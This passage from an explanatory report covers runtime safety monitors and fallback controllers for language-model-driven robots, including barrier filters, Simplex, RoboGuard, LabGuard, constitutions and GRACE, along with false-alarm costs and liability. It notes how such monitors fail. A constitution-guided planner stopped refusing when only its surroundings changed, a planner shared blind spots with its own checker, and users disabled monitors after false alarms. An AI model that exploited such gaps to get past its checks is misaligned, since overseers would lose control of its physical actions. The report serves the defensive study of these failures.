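Agarwal acknowledges that the guarantee has limits. The object's position is only an estimate, and the object can move between updates. If no command satisfies every condition, the filter lets the network's original command through and logs it. An investigator could use that entry to tell exactly when the protection lapsed, but people near the arm would prefer that it stop instead.

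These filters are fast enough to run during every movement. AEGIS adds 0.36 milliseconds per step, and Agarwal's barrier calculation takes at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of steps. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that a slow diagnosis may cause the collision it was meant to prevent. Waiting 7.6 seconds for RoboGuard is tolerable before a robot sets off, but too long when its arm is swinging towards someone. Robots that take spoken requests probably need both a fast filter and a slower check like RoboGuard. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) argues for such layers because an action can be physically safe but still inappropriate or unwanted.

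Designers can also build the conditions into the network's process for generating actions. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) did this on Hu and colleagues' benchmark, and reports 82.8% of runs without a collision and 81.6% of tasks completed. Both figures are better than those for AEGIS, though differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. But an inspector would find it harder to examine the safety mechanism separately from the network.

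### Verified fallback controllers

Agarwal's filter has no safe controller to take over when it runs out of options. The Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, supplies one. It pairs the high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one, and a decision module switches to the verified controller when the robot nears the edge of its safe region. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds that the module can switch back once the robot is safe and stable again.

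The backup doesn't have to do the robot's job. A delivery robot's backup could simply brake. Rose's care robot would need one that could also raise an alarm without relying on the hub in her flat.

Each switch reduces performance somewhat, so designers try to avoid unnecessary ones. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant in which the safe controller sends limited information to the complex one to prevent them. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares Simplex with the alternatives. Barrier filters can cause chatter, where the robot's commands flip rapidly back and forth, and they have to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Blending two controllers gradually is hard to verify. The paper recommends Simplex where computing power is limited and timing is tight.

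A backup is less useful if it shares the main controller's mistakes. *GURU* (2026) reports that the main worry about duplicated digital systems in nuclear plants is a software fault present in every copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. RoboGuard's tests instead used GPT-4o both to plan the robot's actions and to write the safety formulas. If GPT-4o misses a hazard, it may propose a dangerous plan and also leave out the formula that would have blocked it. Using a different model for the formulas would be an easy improvement.

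### Rules in ordinary language

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that a model applies to each situation, so it can include rules that nobody knows how to write as a formula. *SciFi-Benchmark* points out that handwritten constitutions cover rare dangers poorly. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) therefore had models write rules from examples of undesirable situations and then amend them. Amending one constitution raised the share of benchmark answers that matched the desired ones from 68.7% to 80.6%, so about one in five was still wrong.

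The same constitution can also produce different decisions about the same request. *Refusals That Bend* (2026) found that a robot planner with a constitution sometimes stopped refusing a request when only its surroundings had changed. This is a serious weakness for legal purposes, because someone who reads the constitution still can't tell what the robot will do.

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, use a model to translate each rule, and ordinary code to enforce it. For the laboratory rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite (bleach), the translation contains these fields:

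| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Substances | HCl, NaClO |
| Actions covered | pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | the destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | high |
| Response | block |

A chemist can check these fields before the robot handles any acid, so this approach is much easier to hold to law than a constitution. The chemist would have plenty to correct, because on rules from unfamiliar sources the best translator exactly matched the reference condition only 23.1% of the time, although some of its other answers may have meant the same thing.

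Better translation reduced both kinds of error. In simulated runs, unsafe events fell from 39.5% with the basic translator to 23.8% with the best one, and false interventions fell from 11.3% to 6.2%. Engineers can therefore sometimes make a monitor safer and less obstructive at the same time. These figures don't measure the effect of adding a monitor, because both versions had one.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a governor that reasons about which rules matter most. Its Moral Module works out which kinds of action are permissible. The Decision-Making Module, which can contain almost any learned agent, picks the most useful of these, and a Guard blocks any action outside the permissible kinds. A Moral Advisor, such as a person or a committee, corrects the system's reasons after a mistake.

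Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with an AI therapy assistant, not a robot. The assistant keeps a patient's location private even though the patient is in danger, so the advisor adds a stronger reason to report foreseeable harm. Later, a patient asks the assistant not to intervene, and GRACE has no ranking between that wish and the duty to report. The choice then passes to the Decision-Making Module, so the unverified part of the system makes the hardest moral decision. An investigator could at least see that neither reason outranked the other. Jahn and colleagues leave measuring lost performance and extra computation to future work.

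*Mechanical Conscience*, which proposed keeping a running total of a robot's small departures from acceptable behaviour, also describes a filter. It replaces the robot's command u₀ with the command u that minimises

‖u − u₀‖² + ηΨ(u)

where Ψ(u) is the weighted size of all the rule violations and η is how heavily they count. This puts a price on breaking a rule instead of forbidding it. If η is small, the robot may still break a rule when obeying it would mean a large change of course.

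In a simulation of four agents crossing a shared space, the full system cut near-collisions from 18.7% of time steps to 2.4%, while completed tasks fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. Rules that covered each agent separately cut near-collisions only to 17.9%. Nobody has yet tested the filter on physical robots, which the paper calls the next priority.

### What a restriction costs in theory

Let A be the set of actions open to a robot, and let V(a) be how well action a serves its task. If a monitor permits only a subset M of those actions, then

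max V(a) over M ≤ max V(a) over A

because every action in M is also in A. The two sides are equal when M contains an action as good as the best in A, and the restriction then costs nothing.

Suppose a robot can reach Rose's kitchen in 20 seconds through the hall, 30 seconds through the living room or 50 seconds through the bedroom. If the hall floor is wet and a rule forbids crossing wet floors, the fastest permitted route takes 10 seconds longer. If the monitor also mistakes the living-room rug for a spill, the robot has to go through the bedroom and loses another 20 seconds.

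The monitor causes only those 20 seconds of delay. The first 10 come from the rule itself and would also slow a robot that obeyed it without a monitor. Published comparisons rarely separate the two delays, so a monitor can seem to slow a robot down simply because the unmonitored robot was breaking rules to save time.

Researchers who train robots by trial and error have proved limits on the avoidable loss of capability. Their method uses a "shield" that removes unsafe actions before the robot chooses. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that its shield keeps risk below a set limit while still allowing the robot to score close to the best any safe robot could. The shield in *ProSh* (2025) changes nothing when the robot's behaviour already meets the safety limit. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives similar guarantees when the probabilities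 in the model are uncertain. All three results depend on the model or estimates that the shield uses, so they don't rule out the mistake about the rug.

The inequality also applies only to the best achievable score, and learned controllers often fall short of that. AEGIS could therefore raise the completion rate from 57.8% to 67.5% without contradicting it, by removing actions that the network would have been wrong to take.

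### Eight bad plans in a thousand

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 plans, of which 8 break a rule, and its monitor catches 95% of the bad plans but also stops 3% of the good ones:

| | Stopped | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bad plans | 7.6 | 0.4 |
| 992 good plans | 29.8 | 962.2 |

The monitor stops about 8 bad plans and 30 good ones, so roughly four out of five of its alarms are false. Because good plans outnumber bad ones 124 to 1, even a small error rate on the good ones produces many false alarms.

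Benchmarks with equal numbers of harmful and harmless tasks hide this problem. A monitor would stop about 743 of the 992 good plans at the rate Wang and colleagues measured for RoboSafe with DeepSeek-V3.2, and about 27 at Llama Guard's rate.

Whether 30 needless stops are too many depends on the harm that the monitor prevents. If a bad plan does c times as much harm as a needless stop, the monitor is worth having when

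7.6c > 29.8, or c > 3.9

Knocking Rose over does far more than four times the harm of bringing her tea late. This monitor is therefore clearly worthwhile for that rule, but probably not for a rule against leaving cupboard doors open.

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, criticises existing robot monitors for setting their thresholds without regard to the cost of each kind of error. For a monitor that estimates the probability p that a plan is bad, the calculation is simple. It should stop the plan when

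p > 1 / (1 + c)

which is 20% if a bad plan is 4 times as harmful as a needless stop, and 1% if it is 99 times as harmful. One threshold for every rule makes little sense.

An unsure robot can also ask a person, which Derner treats as a third option besides acting and refusing. Asking is less disruptive than refusing, but someone who answers 37 questions and finds that 30 were unnecessary may start saying yes without reading them. Derner also cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused. Owners who dislike refusals will look for ways around the monitor, as George McGee did when he kept restarting Autopilot after its warnings had locked him out. False alarms can therefore let bad plans through by leading somebody to switch the monitor off.

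### When a monitor adds capability

If a hospital would accept a learned controller only with a monitor, the fair comparison is between the roughly 963 errands the robot completes with the monitor and whatever the hospital could do with a simpler robot or none. The 1,000 errands it could complete without the monitor are the wrong baseline, because the hospital wouldn't let the robot operate that way.

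This is roughly how cautious industries treat learned software. *GURU* lists flight control and spacecraft among the uses of verified fallbacks, and notes that European and American aviation guidance puts learned components through a process that includes independent verification. In a review, the US nuclear regulator expects physics-based models in the most safety-critical roles. A verified backup could let such industries use a learned component without giving it final control over the system's actions.

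The argument is sound, but the evidence for it comes from engineering practice. None of the on-and-off tests above measured whether a monitor led anyone to permit a robot.

Allowing robots to operate because they have a monitor can also expose people to more bad plans, since without the monitor the robots might never have left the laboratory. The monitor in the example misses 0.4 bad plans for every 1,000 plans it checks, so a thousand robots that each made 100 plans a day would carry out 40 bad plans daily. A regulator should therefore ask how many bad plans get through in normal use, as well as what percentage the monitor catches.

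### Proved, tested or only written down

In RoboGuard, a single rule can involve a stated intention, a test result and a proof. The designers wrote the rule "do not physically harm anyone", which establishes only what they intended. Ravichandran and colleagues tested whether the second language model turns such rules into suitable formulas, and in their trials it usually did. They proved only that the final plan satisfies whatever formulas the model produced. A maker that called the robot "provably harmless" because of that proof would mislead its customers.

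The other designs divide up differently:

| Design | Proved | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | gripper misses the obstacle if the ellipsoids are right | collisions in 31.1% of simulated runs |
| LabGuard | nothing about the translation | 23.8% unsafe events in simulated runs |
| Robot constitutions | nothing | 80.6% on a benchmark, after amendment |
| *Mechanical Conscience* | a heavier weight on the rules never increases expected violations, if the robot plans optimally | four simulated agents |
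| GRACE | nothing yet | early prototypes, with the main evaluation still to come |

In court, it matters whether the maker has proved that the robot obeys a rule, tested that it does, or only written the rule down. With a proof, the argument is about whether its assumptions held at the time of the accident. With tests, the two sides can argue about whether the tests resembled the accident. A rule that is only written down may even help the injured person, because it shows that the maker foresaw the danger and had no evidence that the robot would avoid it.

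Each time the monitor checks a plan, the recorder should keep the written rules, the map, the formulas, the plan and the monitor's decision. An investigator could then tell whether the rules didn't cover the danger, the model translated them badly, somebody was missing from the map or the checking software failed. RoboGuard uses about 4,330 tokens (pieces of words) per check, or very roughly 17 kB of text. A thousand checks would take about 17 MB, less than one second of uncompressed video from the simulated hospital robot's camera.
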